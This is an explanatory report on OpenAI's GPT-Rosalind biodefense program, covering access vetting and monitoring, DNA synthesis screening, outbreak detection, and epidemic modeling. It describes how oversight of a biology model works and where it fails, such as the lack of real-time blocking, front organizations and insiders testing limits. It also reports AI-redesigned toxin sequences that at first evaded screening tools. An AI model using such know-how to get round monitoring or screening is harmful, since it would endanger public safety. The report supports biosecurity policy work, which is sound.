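OpenAI monitors customers using automated classifiers that flag risky content, account- or organization-level indicators, information from the customer, and, "where available", specialist review. It looks for signs of weapons work, malicious cyber activity, unauthorized access, and use that departs materially from the approved purpose. It also tries to watch for unresolved security problems, lapses in access controls, and changes in who uses the model. Even a harmless expansion, such as adding a partner hospital's staff, could therefore lead to questions.

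GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has no real-time blocking, so OpenAI would act after the contractor had read the answers. It could ask the nonprofit for an explanation, monitor the account more closely, require better controls, or narrow or revoke access. OpenAI might take no action beyond requesting information if the nonprofit removed the contractor and tightened its rules, but revocation would be a natural next step if the nonprofit ignored OpenAI.

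OpenAI did not commit to that order, to a warning before revocation, or to specialist review of every case. It explained that the review depends on how the customer uses the model and what information OpenAI has. For example, OpenAI does not store requests from customers with Zero Data Retention, so reviewers would have less to examine. Approval for GPT-Rosalind does not include this arrangement. Not committing to a fixed process also lets OpenAI act quickly when the danger looks serious. For the nonprofit, though, it means a health department could come to depend on a tool that might lose its main component without notice.

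### How this compares with published proposals

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes rules for deciding who should get access to such tools. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, after interviewing tool developers, funders and other experts. The framework sorts tools into four risk levels, with stricter requirements for users as the risk rises. People who use a tool through an API would face looser requirements than people who download the model, because a host can monitor an API and switch it off but can't recall a downloaded copy.

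Even for the riskiest tools, Carter and Butchello would ask an API user only for a reason to use the tool, but would ask anyone who wants to download it for a specific project. OpenAI is stricter than this, since it keeps GPT-Rosalind on its own systems and still asks sponsored applicants for a specific project.

OpenAI's vetting may be less strict about individuals. For API access to the riskiest tools, Carter and Butchello would verify a user's identity by call or government-issued identification, and look for a link to the scientific community, such as publications. OpenAI verifies the people who apply for and accept institutional access, but lets the customer choose the other users. The comparison is loose because Carter and Butchello wrote mainly about models trained on biological data, such as protein sequences and genomes, rather than language models that answer questions.

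DNA manufacturers go further for orders that resemble a pathogen or toxin. They often want documents proving that the customer's institution is legitimate and a signature from its biosafety officer. But they ship physical material, while GPT-Rosalind gives its users only information.

Feldman and colleagues argue that a company hosting a model should check whether it can trust the user as well as screen content, because software can't reliably predict whether a newly designed protein would be dangerous. They base their design on banking rules against money laundering. A research institution would vouch for each user, and the host would screen the model's output in real time and watch for suspicious patterns over months.

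In their example, a researcher with an approved influenza vaccine project generates sequences resembling viral proteins. The system flags them, but a reviewer sees that they fit the project and lets the work continue. The same sequences from someone who claimed to study mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy, would lead to a closer review. OpenAI similarly compares activity with the approved purpose, which is how it might catch the contractor in Lima.

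OpenAI's June design is weaker than the one Feldman and colleagues propose in two ways. Their design would let the host freeze a suspicious output until someone reviewed it. OpenAI could not do this with GPT-Rosalind-5.5 because it had chosen not to block answers in real time. Their design would also require a person to review every case before the host suspends or revokes access, which OpenAI does not promise. OpenAI acknowledges that some legitimate research may need review in context, which is a good reason to promise human review.

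Feldman and colleagues would also have hosts share lists of expelled users. Otherwise, a contractor who lost access to GPT-Rosalind could apply to another developer the next day. OpenAI does not describe such an exchange in the system card. A shared list would make revocation a stronger deterrent, but it would also shut out a wrongly expelled scientist everywhere, so it would need a good appeals process. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each host.

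Carter and Butchello are particularly concerned that tests of legitimacy tend to favor rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, especially in the Global South. OpenAI lowers the barriers of price and geography by making sponsored access free and open to applicants worldwide, but the security duties are a bigger obstacle for a group of six. OpenAI defends these duties on the grounds that a more capable model should stay within accountable organizations, and that lowering the bar for small groups would make them an obvious target for someone trying to gain access improperly. To get around this, Feldman and colleagues suggest letting an established institution sponsor outsiders, vet them and take responsibility for them. A Peruvian university could do that for the nonprofit.

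OpenAI has also introduced tiers. According to the help page, the Discovery tier is for everyday scientific work and uses GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with stricter monitoring, while the Research tier is for frontier biology and includes GPT-Rosalind-6. The nonprofit's data analysis and coding sound like Discovery work. The tiers are close to what Carter and Butchello recommend, and they could let OpenAI set lighter requirements for applicants who need only the Discovery tier.

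None of these designs would reliably stop a government that set up a front organization, as Feldman and colleagues concede. A state-funded impostor could look more convincing than the honest nonprofit in Lima, with better paperwork and a full-time security officer. They also concede that an insider who does real work while slowly testing the limits is hard to catch. They expect vetting to work best against people acting alone.

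Jaime Yassif of NTI wrote that the organization would next define clear risk tiers for models and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. CEPI, which received access to GPT-Rosalind in May, plans tiered access to its own pandemic-preparedness platform, so it will also have to vet its own applicants.

### Who reviews OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI decides whom to admit, monitors those it admits and decides whether to remove them. Its internal Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards plan for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as a whole, but that review did not cover individual applicants. In the announcement, the application page and the system card, OpenAI described no outside body that reviews its decisions. Under the general rules, an applicant with a question about a decision should follow the instructions in the notice or contact OpenAI Support, which is not an independent appeal.

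OpenAI has practical reasons to decide alone which users to approve, since it has the usage data and would take much of the blame if an approved user caused harm. But outside vetting already exists for other sensitive research. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States, institutions control access day to day, but the Department of Justice carries out security risk assessments of the people who will handle these materials. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the government could help vet users of the riskiest biological models in a similar way, though they call this the most difficult option because it needs dedicated funding and staff.

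OpenAI named some of the organizations it had accepted, but in those three documents it gave no totals for applications, approvals, refusals or revocations. Carter and Butchello want criteria to be "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied". OpenAI published its criteria in outline, but without totals outsiders can't check whether it applies them consistently, or whether it refuses nonprofits in Lima more often than universities in Boston. OpenAI could publish totals by region and type of organization without revealing the names of refused applicants or the details of suspected misuse, which it has good reason to keep private.

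### Sharing results from sensitive work

OpenAI is paying for work with a public benefit, so it wants others to be able to use the results. It encourages teams to share findings early and gives priority to applicants with a clear plan to license or distribute their work for "maximal public benefit and sharing".

Most of this is easy for the nonprofit, which can publish its code and methods and help other cities use them. A full report on the tool would also include which viruses it tends to miss and how much virus must be in the sewage before it detects any. Health departments need those facts to know how far to trust a negative result, but someone hoping to avoid detection would want them too.

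In the action plan, OpenAI said that it would share its own high-level findings unless they create information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm. The instructions for applicants contain no such exception, although applicants can propose one in the form's section on responsible use.

Carter and Butchello interviewed people who face the same conflict because journals and funders often require open data. One solution is to release some material to everyone and the rest only to people who pass a check. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science did this with data and tools from a study of weaknesses in DNA screening. The nonprofit could likewise publish its code and average performance, and give the list of blind spots only to health departments that sign an agreement. It should explain this in its application, because a reviewer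 looking for openness might otherwise mistake caution for reluctance to share.

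## Screening DNA orders at Fourth Eon and SecureDNA

Fourth Eon Biosecurity and SecureDNA both work at the step where a digital DNA sequence is made into a physical molecule. Anyone can type out a sequence, but it does nothing until someone makes it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes this step as the key place to catch misuse. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* adds that almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen relies on synthetic DNA or RNA, and that a small number of suppliers and countries handle the complex orders.

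Concern about the misuse of synthetic DNA is more than twenty years old. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Private developers had written screening software by the mid-2000s. In 2006, a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer. Leading suppliers later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen their orders.

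Screening covers only DNA made from scratch, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that there are many other ways to alter DNA, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Gronvall still considers screening necessary but would also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

### How a supplier checks an order

Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene 1,500 nucleotides (DNA letters) long. The supplier checks that the customer is a real institution with a plausible use for the gene. Software then compares the sequence with known dangerous ones, one short stretch at a time, so that it can detect a dangerous section inside a longer harmless sequence. Under the 2024 U.S. rules, each stretch is 200 nucleotides long, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. If the software finds a match, a specialist reviews the order and may ask the customer about it.

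Most matches have an innocent explanation, because dangerous bacteria share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives and vaccine laboratories have good reason to order pieces of viruses. The specialist has to work out whether the matching sequence does anything harmful and whether this customer should have it.

Suppliers can fail at screening even when they have the software. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which researchers placed worrying orders on behalf of a made-up organization with no laboratory. Nearly all the suppliers shipped them, including most of the consortium members tested. Better sequence analysis might have helped, but so would asking where the customer planned to do the work.

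### Similarity and function

Most screening today checks DNA orders for similarity to known pathogens and toxins. It is fast, and a reviewer can see exactly which known sequence an order matched. But it can miss a dangerous protein with an unfamiliar sequence, because a protein's effect depends on its shape and chemistry, and proteins with quite different sequences can have the same effect. AI design tools make unfamiliar sequences easier to produce.

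Function-based screening tries to predict what the ordered molecule would do, whether or not it resembles anything on the list. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that similarity alone may miss risks from AI tools that can separate a molecule's function from any known sequence. Gary Abel is Fourth Eon's chief scientist.

Predicting function is hard, though. In a post also called *Beyond sequence similarity*, Amanfu (2026) combined two AI models trained on biological sequences and caught 85.8% of toxins while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless sequences. Amanfu recommends using the method alongside similarity screening rather than replacing it.

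Similarity screening can also improve. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* reported that in October 2025 Microsoft researchers described using AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that existing screening missed, and then patching the gaps. The project's paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, found that some screening tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences at first. After the patches, the tools detected on average 97% of the sequences most likely to still work like the originals, as judged by computer estimates rather than laboratory experiments.

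Zakaria and colleagues cite later tests in which the patched tools still varied in performance. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) warn that AI agents may have made many current screening methods inadequate without further patches. The three work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity projects, and have long supported screening, which makes their warning somewhat more credible.

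### What the two organizations build

Fourth Eon is developing function-based screening to help laboratories and companies that handle biological materials catch novel designs as well as known threats. Abel said the organization would test GPT-Rosalind in systems that "analyze sequences and generate detailed threat assessments". MATS's *Fourth Eon Biosecurity*, a page for a research fellowship, lists related projects, including studies of how biological AI models work internally and AI agents that analyze sequences.

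The second half of Abel's description seems to fit GPT-Rosalind better than the first. Version 5.5 did very badly at predicting which of several similar proteins would bind a target, so there is little reason to expect it to predict toxicity well from a sequence alone. But it can look up a gene, read the published research on it and explain why a match might matter, much as a specialist does when an order is flagged.

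SecureDNA, which has a base in Basel, Switzerland, offers screening designed to detect short dangerous sequences while keeping customers' orders private. Privacy matters because an unpublished gene can be a valuable trade secret. The Decoder did not report how SecureDNA uses GPT-Rosalind. SecureDNA more likely uses the model to research known hazards or improve its software than to screen orders, because sending every customer's sequence to OpenAI would undo much of that privacy.

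OpenAI's general rules bar GPT-Rosalind from customer-facing products, so a live screening service that called the model would need separate terms. Neither Fourth Eon nor SecureDNA appears to have published any results from its work with GPT-Rosalind since May.

### How much a model could help with false alarms

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a model that reviews flagged orders could be useful. Out of 1,000,000 orders, 10 are dangerous. A screen catches 99% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. GPT-Rosalind, or another model, reviews every flagged order. It dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 98% of the dangerous orders it reviews for a person to check.

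| | Screen alone | Screen and model |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms left for a person | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| Dangerous orders sent to a person (average) | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| Dangerous orders that no person sees (average) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Share of reviewed orders that are dangerous | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 50 |

If each review takes fifteen minutes, the model cuts the work from about 2,500 hours to about 130. But it triples the number of dangerous orders that no one reviews, from one to about three in every 10 million orders. A false alarm takes some staff time and delays a customer, while a wrong dismissal could lead the supplier to ship dangerous material without any staff knowing the order needed review.

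The model might still improve safety overall, because people get careless when 999 of 1,000 alarms are false. The supplier would catch more dangerous orders with the model than without it if reviewers missed more than 2% of those orders when facing 10,000 alarms but none when facing 500.

This calculation assumes that the model performs as well on dangerous orders as on innocent ones. A dangerous customer would try to look ordinary, so a model that dismisses 95% of false alarms might also dismiss the alarm raised by a well-disguised dangerous order. The calculation also assumes that 10 in a million orders are dangerous, but nobody knows the real number. OpenAI has published no figures for how often GPT-Rosalind would dismiss false alarms or real ones.

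Fourth Eon could avoid the worst risk by letting the model write assessments of flagged orders but not dismiss them. If a good assessment cut each review from fifteen minutes to five, reviewers would need about 830 hours instead of 2,500, and a person would still see every order. This would save less time than letting the model dismiss orders, but it looks like the better way to start. The supplier would also learn how often the model's advice was wrong before relying on it.

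### The new U.S. policy

Until recently, U.S. rules for screening DNA orders were unsettled. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and in 2024 the Biden administration required researchers with federal life-sciences funding to buy from suppliers that screened orders. On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days. In August 2026, after cuts to the White House's biosecurity staff, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the replacement had still not appeared. A White House official told the paper that the Biden-era policy was inadequate and that the administration was working to strengthen it.

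The White House finally released the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it takes effect in phases and will be fully in force in October 2027. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

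- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities
- keep its records for at least eight years

The biggest change is that suppliers' screening tools will be independently tested, whereas the 2024 rules relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. NIST will set standards and test the screeners, and the Department of Health and Human Services will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Fourth Eon or SecureDNA would therefore need NIST's approval before a supplier could rely on its screening for these orders. This gives both organizations a reason to show that their tools work, whether or not they use GPT-Rosalind.

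False alarms also matter more under the new policy, because screeners must report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. Ten thousand mistaken reports would inconvenience everyone involved. NIST has not yet standardized the reporting procedures, which will probably determine how much screeners can sort through flagged orders before reporting them.

A violation can lead to immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, apart from limited offline use. The requirement does not cover machines already in laboratories, though the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy them back.

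Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy, but criticized its minimum order length and its restriction to federally funded researchers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of U.S. research on human pathogens has no federal funding, which would leave it outside the policy.

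### Congress and other countries

Only Congress can readily close that gap. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector, and the House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. In June, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) carried a call from scientists, security experts and former White House officials for mandatory screening. Major U.S. synthesis companies have also endorsed legislation covering the whole market, which makes sense, since they already pay for screening and some competitors don't.

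Neither bill had become law by late November. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the legislation because unfinished bills expire with the old Congress.

The European Union is considering the strictest rules. Under a proposal from December 2025, every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU would have to screen orders or face fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the proposal in 2027. Britain published detailed but voluntary guidance in 2024. A New Zealand bill that would make screening compulsory has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national screening rules, although two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the industry consortium.

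### What a better tool can do where screening is optional

A better screening tool helps only if suppliers use it. Zakaria and colleagues found public evidence of screening at only 69 of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, and the largest suppliers, which fill many of the orders, commonly screen. But researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the companies they used.

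Suppose half of all dangerous orders go to suppliers that screen, and those suppliers stop 90% of them. Screening then stops 45% of all dangerous orders. Improving the tools until they stop 99% raises the total to only 49.5%, while keeping the old tools but extending screening to cover 80% of dangerous orders raises it to 72%. These figures overstate the benefit of better tools, because a dangerous customer would look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

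IFP estimates that roughly 80% of suppliers need to screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. Partial coverage could work as long as a bad actor can't tell which suppliers would let an order through. Sentinel Bio has a similar goal for 2030 and wants 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. A project like Fourth Eon's is mostly relevant to the goal of accurate screening.

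American buyers account for about 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases, and Mehta and Hopkins argue that U.S. requirements could cover about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the U.S. But the November policy applies only to purchases by federally funded researchers, so it will cover a smaller share unless suppliers choose to screen all customers.

Better tools could still persuade some suppliers to start screening. Zakaria and colleagues note that companies that skip screening can offer lower prices and faster delivery, while everyone benefits from the screening that their competitors pay for. Fewer false alarms would shrink that advantage. At the rates in the example above, a small supplier with 10,000 orders a year would have about 100 false alarms, which would take 25 hours to review. With the model, it would have about five, which would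 take a little over an hour. The supplier would still have to check its customers, and where the law requires neither screening nor customer checks, it could keep skipping both.

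## Detecting outbreaks, modeling their spread and planning the response

Through Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI invites developers to work on detecting outbreaks, estimating how fast they will grow and deciding how to respond. Public-health agencies have to do all three when a virus jumps from an animal to a farmer or is already spreading, because checks on DNA orders can't stop such outbreaks.

### How health agencies notice an outbreak

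In the United States, outbreak detection usually starts when sick people seek care. Emergency departments send data on their visits to systems such as the CDC's BioSense, which flags unusual numbers. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) explains why this approach detected COVID-19 too late. Many people have to fall ill and seek care before visits rise noticeably, and the first American patients arrived during flu season with flu-like symptoms. People who feel fine, or who can't get to a hospital, don't appear in the data.

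Laboratory reports are more precise, but laboratories mostly test for diseases they already know. BioWatch, a federal program that began in 2003, has the same limitation. It runs about 600 air collectors in more than thirty jurisdictions to detect an attack with an airborne agent. Staff take the samples to a laboratory, and it takes 12 to 36 hours to determine whether there is a threat. BioWatch played no part in detecting COVID-19, which spread from person to person in places it didn't monitor.

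Wastewater monitoring can give earlier warning. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite research that found the COVID-19 virus in sewage four to seven days before clinical cases surged. The federal government spent about $500 million between 2021 and 2024 on a national monitoring system that covers roughly 47% of the population, mostly through large urban treatment plants. Covering the rest would cost more per person because each rural plant serves far fewer people.

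Most of these sites use PCR, a method that copies and detects chosen genetic sequences, so they detect only the pathogens they test for. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, including material that matches no known organism. It costs much more than PCR, though the price is falling. IFP's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes that the United States spend up to $100 million a year on a federal metagenomic system in which AI models would analyze billions of sequenced fragments a day.

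SecureBio, which tests OpenAI's models for biological risk, already runs a smaller version, a detection project formerly called the Nucleic Acid Observatory. The profile *Jeff Kaufman* (2026) describes the project's aim as catching "stealth pandemics" before they spread beyond control. Kaufman leads the project, and his *Transcript* (jefftk, 2026) traces how it grew from a concept to a running system.

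### Where a language model could help with detection

A language model can't practically read every fragment. A billion fragments a day, at 150 DNA letters each, would be 150 billion letters, most of them from ordinary bacteria. Specialized software has to discard the familiar fragments and then look for anything unusual in the rest.

Much of the search for anomalies is also simple arithmetic. Suppose a treatment plant normally has 200 fragments of some virus family per million, with a standard deviation of 40. If the health department sets its alarm at three standard deviations above normal, any result over 320 triggers it. Good software also adjusts for the season, rainfall and changes in laboratory methods. A language model could help write that software, which can then run without the model.

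GPT-Rosalind looks more useful after an unusual sequence has been detected. Someone then has to find out what the sequence resembles, read the research on its relatives, check whether nearby hospitals have reported odd cases, and explain the findings to an official who may not be a biologist. OpenAI lists such work in its June action plan, including sorting sequence information and combining clinical, genomic, agricultural and environmental data. Restricted access might also matter at this stage, for instance when someone needs to know whether a mutation helps a virus spread.

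Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call AI the only practical way to combine data on this scale. Their claim is about AI in general, much of which doesn't use language models. Shankar Sundaram, whose program at Livermore is working with OpenAI, is one of their contributing authors, but they credit Ashish Jha for the work on detection systems.

OpenAI calls the uses it lists "potential applications" and reports no results for them. It asks governments and health agencies to provide places to test them and to work out where AI improves speed or signal quality.

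### False alarms

A monitoring system also has to keep false alarms rare. A network of 500 treatment plants that each test one sample a week would test 26,000 samples a year. If 1% of normal samples triggered an alarm, health departments would get about 260 false alarms a year, or five a week. Each one would take staff away from other work, and a few mistaken public warnings could make people ignore the next warning.

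The departments could wait for a second sample a week later before acting. That would cut false alarms to about 2.6 a year if errors in the two samples were independent, but often they won't be. For example, a poultry plant might put bird viruses into the same sewer every week, so the second sample would look just as alarming as the first.

A language model could help here by searching permits and local records to find the poultry plant. It could also produce a convincing but wrong harmless explanation for a real outbreak. In early 2020, flu was a reasonable explanation for a rise in respiratory illness, but it was wrong. A useful test of GPT-Rosalind would therefore have to include real outbreaks with plausible harmless explanations and count how often the model led experts to dismiss those outbreaks.

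### What a few days are worth

Epidemiologists often start with the SIR model, which divides a population of N people into three groups: susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered (R). Three equations describe how the groups change over time:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and γ is the daily rate at which infectious people recover. A person stays infectious for 1/γ days on average, so in a fully susceptible population each infects R₀ = β/γ others. If R₀ is above 1, the outbreak grows.

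If a virus has β = 0.3 and γ = 0.15 per day, people are infectious for about 6.7 days and R₀ is 2. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt = (β − γ)I = 0.15I. The number of infectious people then grows as e^(0.15t), doubling every ln 2/0.15, or about 4.6, days. In 14 days it grows by a factor of e^2.1, or about 8.2. If a city with 1,000 infectious people waited two weeks to act, it would have about 8,200.

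This assumes that people mix evenly, that nobody travels in or out, that β and γ stay constant until the city acts, and that recovered people are immune. It also assumes that people can infect others as soon as they catch the virus. That last assumption matters a lot. If there is an average delay of three days before people become infectious, the same β and γ give a doubling time of about 7.9 days, and the benefit of acting early shrinks:

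| How much sooner the city acts | Infections compared with acting later, no delay | Infections compared with acting later, three-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 55% | 70% |
| 7 days | 35% | 54% |
| 14 days | 12% | 29% |

The four to seven days of warning that wastewater testing gave for COVID-19 would still be valuable under either version, provided officials used them. By the same arithmetic, if people became infectious immediately, infections would nearly triple while the health department waited for the second weekly sample. If it instead retested part of the original sample the next day, they would grow by only about 16%. Retesting would catch a laboratory error, but it wouldn't rule out the poultry plant as the source.

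Early warning also does little if nobody can act on it. The United States and South Korea both detected their first COVID-19 case on January 20, 2020. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe how South Korea quickly authorized tests at public and private laboratories and was soon running about 20,000 a day. In the United States, the only authorized test came from the CDC, and contamination during manufacturing made its results invalid. Other American laboratories could make accurate tests. Federal rules kept them from using those tests on patients until late February, and detecting the virus a week earlier with a language model would not have changed those rules.

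In the basic model, if the city's measures have no effect, about 80% of the population eventually catches this virus, no matter when the city acted. Starting with one eighth as many infections therefore does not necessarily reduce the final total by the same proportion.

### Can language models forecast an epidemic?

Forecasters extend the basic SIR model with age groups, vaccination, travel and changes in behavior, or use statistical methods that look for patterns in past data instead of using equations. The CDC's COVID-19 forecasting project collects predictions from many expert teams and combines them into an ensemble. Averaging tends to cancel out the teams' individual errors, so it is hard for any one team to be more accurate than the ensemble.

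PandemicLLM, which Du and colleagues described in *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (2025), uses a language model to make the forecast itself. The researchers adapted Meta's Llama 2 models to process case and hospital figures together with information that is hard to put into an equation, such as the wording of public-health policies and reports on new variants. The model predicted how COVID-19 hospitalizations would change over the next one to three weeks, choosing among five categories from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase. The researchers tested it on all 50 U.S. states over 19 months and found that it outperformed existing models.

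This is a sensible use of a language model, because a new variant may show up in a written report before it affects the hospital figures. But a hospital manager who is told to expect a "substantial increase" doesn't know whether to prepare 20 beds or 200. The test also used past data, which is a particular problem for language models because their training text may describe what happened next.

In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün and colleagues, 2025), Google used a language model to write forecasting programs instead of forecasts. The programs predicted new COVID-19 hospital admissions across U.S. states and territories up to a month ahead. The system repeatedly scored programs on past data, picked promising ones, and had the model rewrite them. Programs scored better when their predicted ranges were narrow but still contained the real number.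 Fourteen of the resulting programs beat the CDC's ensemble.

I find this the more encouraging result for health agencies, as it gives them something they can inspect.

An epidemiologist can read the code, rerun it on new data and see why it predicts a surge. But the comparison was retrospective, and among many programs tested on a past season, some will do well partly by luck. A stronger test would record the forecasts before the admissions happen.

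Neither experiment tested GPT-Rosalind. PandemicLLM used Llama 2, Google used its own Gemini models, and both papers appeared before OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind.

The Google result also suggests that modelers may not need GPT-Rosalind. Writing forecasting software takes coding and statistics, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is about as good at both as the general model it came from. General models are also unlikely to refuse questions about hospital admissions, so modelers probably don't need a restricted biology model to avoid refusals. The program's main benefit to an epidemiology group may be that OpenAI pays for its use of the model.

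Forecasting hospital admissions is also easier than predicting a policy's effects. Cities often impose restrictions when cases are close to their peak and would soon fall anyway. A program trained on that history might overestimate the effect of restrictions and still forecast next week's admissions well. An official deciding whether to close schools needs to know what would happen with and without the closure, which neither experiment measured.

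### Planning the response

Suppose the city has detected the virus from the earlier example and has no vaccine. It can reduce β with non-pharmaceutical interventions. Say cleaner indoor air cuts β by 20% and distancing cuts it by half. With cleaner air alone, β falls to 0.24 and infections keep growing, doubling every 7.7 days. With distancing alone, β falls to 0.15, the same as γ, so infections stay level. If the city does both and the effects multiply, β falls to 0.12 and infections halve about every 23 days.

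Timing still matters a great deal. At that rate, each person who is infectious when the measures begin leads to about four more infections before the outbreak dies out. A city that starts the measures with 1,000 infectious people would have about 4,000 further infections. If it started two weeks later, it would have about 33,000, and it would need to keep the measures in place for about 70 days just to get back down to 1,000 infectious people. These figures optimistically assume that people keep following the rules for months.

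In its action plan, OpenAI says AI might help develop and deploy better respiratory protection, clean-air technology and infection control. A model could review the research on air filters or help design a trial, but whether a school buys the filters depends more on its budget.

Resource allocation is another task OpenAI lists. If a city splits 40,000 respirators evenly between two hospitals, one using 6,000 a day and the other 2,000, the first runs out in just over three days while the second has enough for ten. If it sends 30,000 to the first and 10,000 to the second, both have enough for five days. A spreadsheet can do this calculation, but getting the right numbers is harder when hospitals report in different ways, such as in single respirators, in boxes of 20, or in a days-old email. A language model could help put these reports into one format, but someone would need to check the results,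 because reading boxes as single respirators would understate a hospital's stock by a factor of 20.

Agencies rehearse such decisions in tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an invented emergency while an organizer gives them new information. A language model could write the scenarios, play a hospital director or governor, and afterward look for gaps in the plan. That would make exercises cheaper, so a small county could hold one every few months.

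OpenAI proposes testing its tools in such exercises, with expert review and "clear measures of whether readiness improves", but doesn't say what those measures would be. Useful measures would include how long officials take to make the first correct decision, how many essential steps they miss, and whether they assign staff or supplies they don't have. These would be better than judging a plan by its length or writing quality, since language models easily produce polished plans.

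Researchers could run a fair experiment by giving the same invented outbreak to 60 county health departments. Twenty would use GPT-Rosalind, twenty an ordinary general model, and twenty their usual tools. Experts would grade the decisions without knowing which group had made them. Three months later, the departments would face a new scenario without AI, to test whether the officials had learned anything or had only relied on the model. OpenAI could easily afford this experiment, which would provide much better evidence than testimonials from partners.

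Livermore scientists proposed in 2016 that designers of warning systems should settle in advance what responses are available, how confident officials must be before choosing one, and who decides. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues endorse this principle. A county could use a language model to draft those rules, but it would still need officials with the authority to approve them and staff to carry them out.

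That staff may shrink. Buntz reported that President Trump's fiscal 2027 budget request would cut $356 million from the federal office responsible for preparedness and response and eliminate the Hospital Preparedness Program, though it would spare the national stockpile and work on medical countermeasures. Congress decides the budget, and if it agreed to these cuts, free access to GPT-Rosalind would not make up for them.

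### Who in the program works on these tasks

OpenAI said in May that the work of its first group of developers ranged from prevention and early detection to societal resilience. Fourth Eon and SecureDNA work on DNA screening, which takes place before an outbreak. Two of the institutions OpenAI named alongside its government access have the clearest background in outbreak detection among the partners.

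In the late 1990s, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed ESSENCE, the software that now underlies the CDC's BioSense. Livermore's BioRadar model combines environmental, clinical, genomic and behavioral data to look for departures from normal. Either institution would be a good place to test GPT-Rosalind on detection. But the work OpenAI announced with them concerns proteins and medical countermeasures, and OpenAI did not say that ESSENCE or BioRadar would use GPT-Rosalind.

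Valthos, a New York company founded in 2024, builds AI systems that identify biological threats from their genetic sequences and help update medicines against them. In October 2025 it announced that it had raised $30 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats*. In a post, Valthos named the OpenAI Startup Fund, Lux Capital and Founders Fund among its investors.

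The $30 million is the total from all investors, and PYMNTS doesn't give the OpenAI Startup Fund's share. Built In's company profile, *Valthos*, thanks "OpenAI" without mentioning the fund, which blurs the difference between an investment by the fund and one by OpenAI itself. The funding announcement came seven months before Rosalind Biodefense began, so it doesn't show that Valthos takes part in the program or uses GPT-Rosalind.

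## Countermeasures at Lawrence Livermore, Johns Hopkins and CEPI

Distancing and cleaner air can slow an outbreak, but ending one often takes a vaccine or a drug. Livermore, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and CEPI, the three institutions OpenAI named alongside government access to GPT-Rosalind, all work on such countermeasures. CEPI's case is the most revealing because OpenAI gave it access to the model twelve days into an international Ebola emergency.

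### From a candidate to a usable product

A team usually starts with a target, such as the protein a virus uses to enter cells. The team then designs a candidate, such as a vaccine that trains the immune system to recognize the target or a drug that blocks it. It tests the candidate in cells and animals and works out how to make it in consistent batches.

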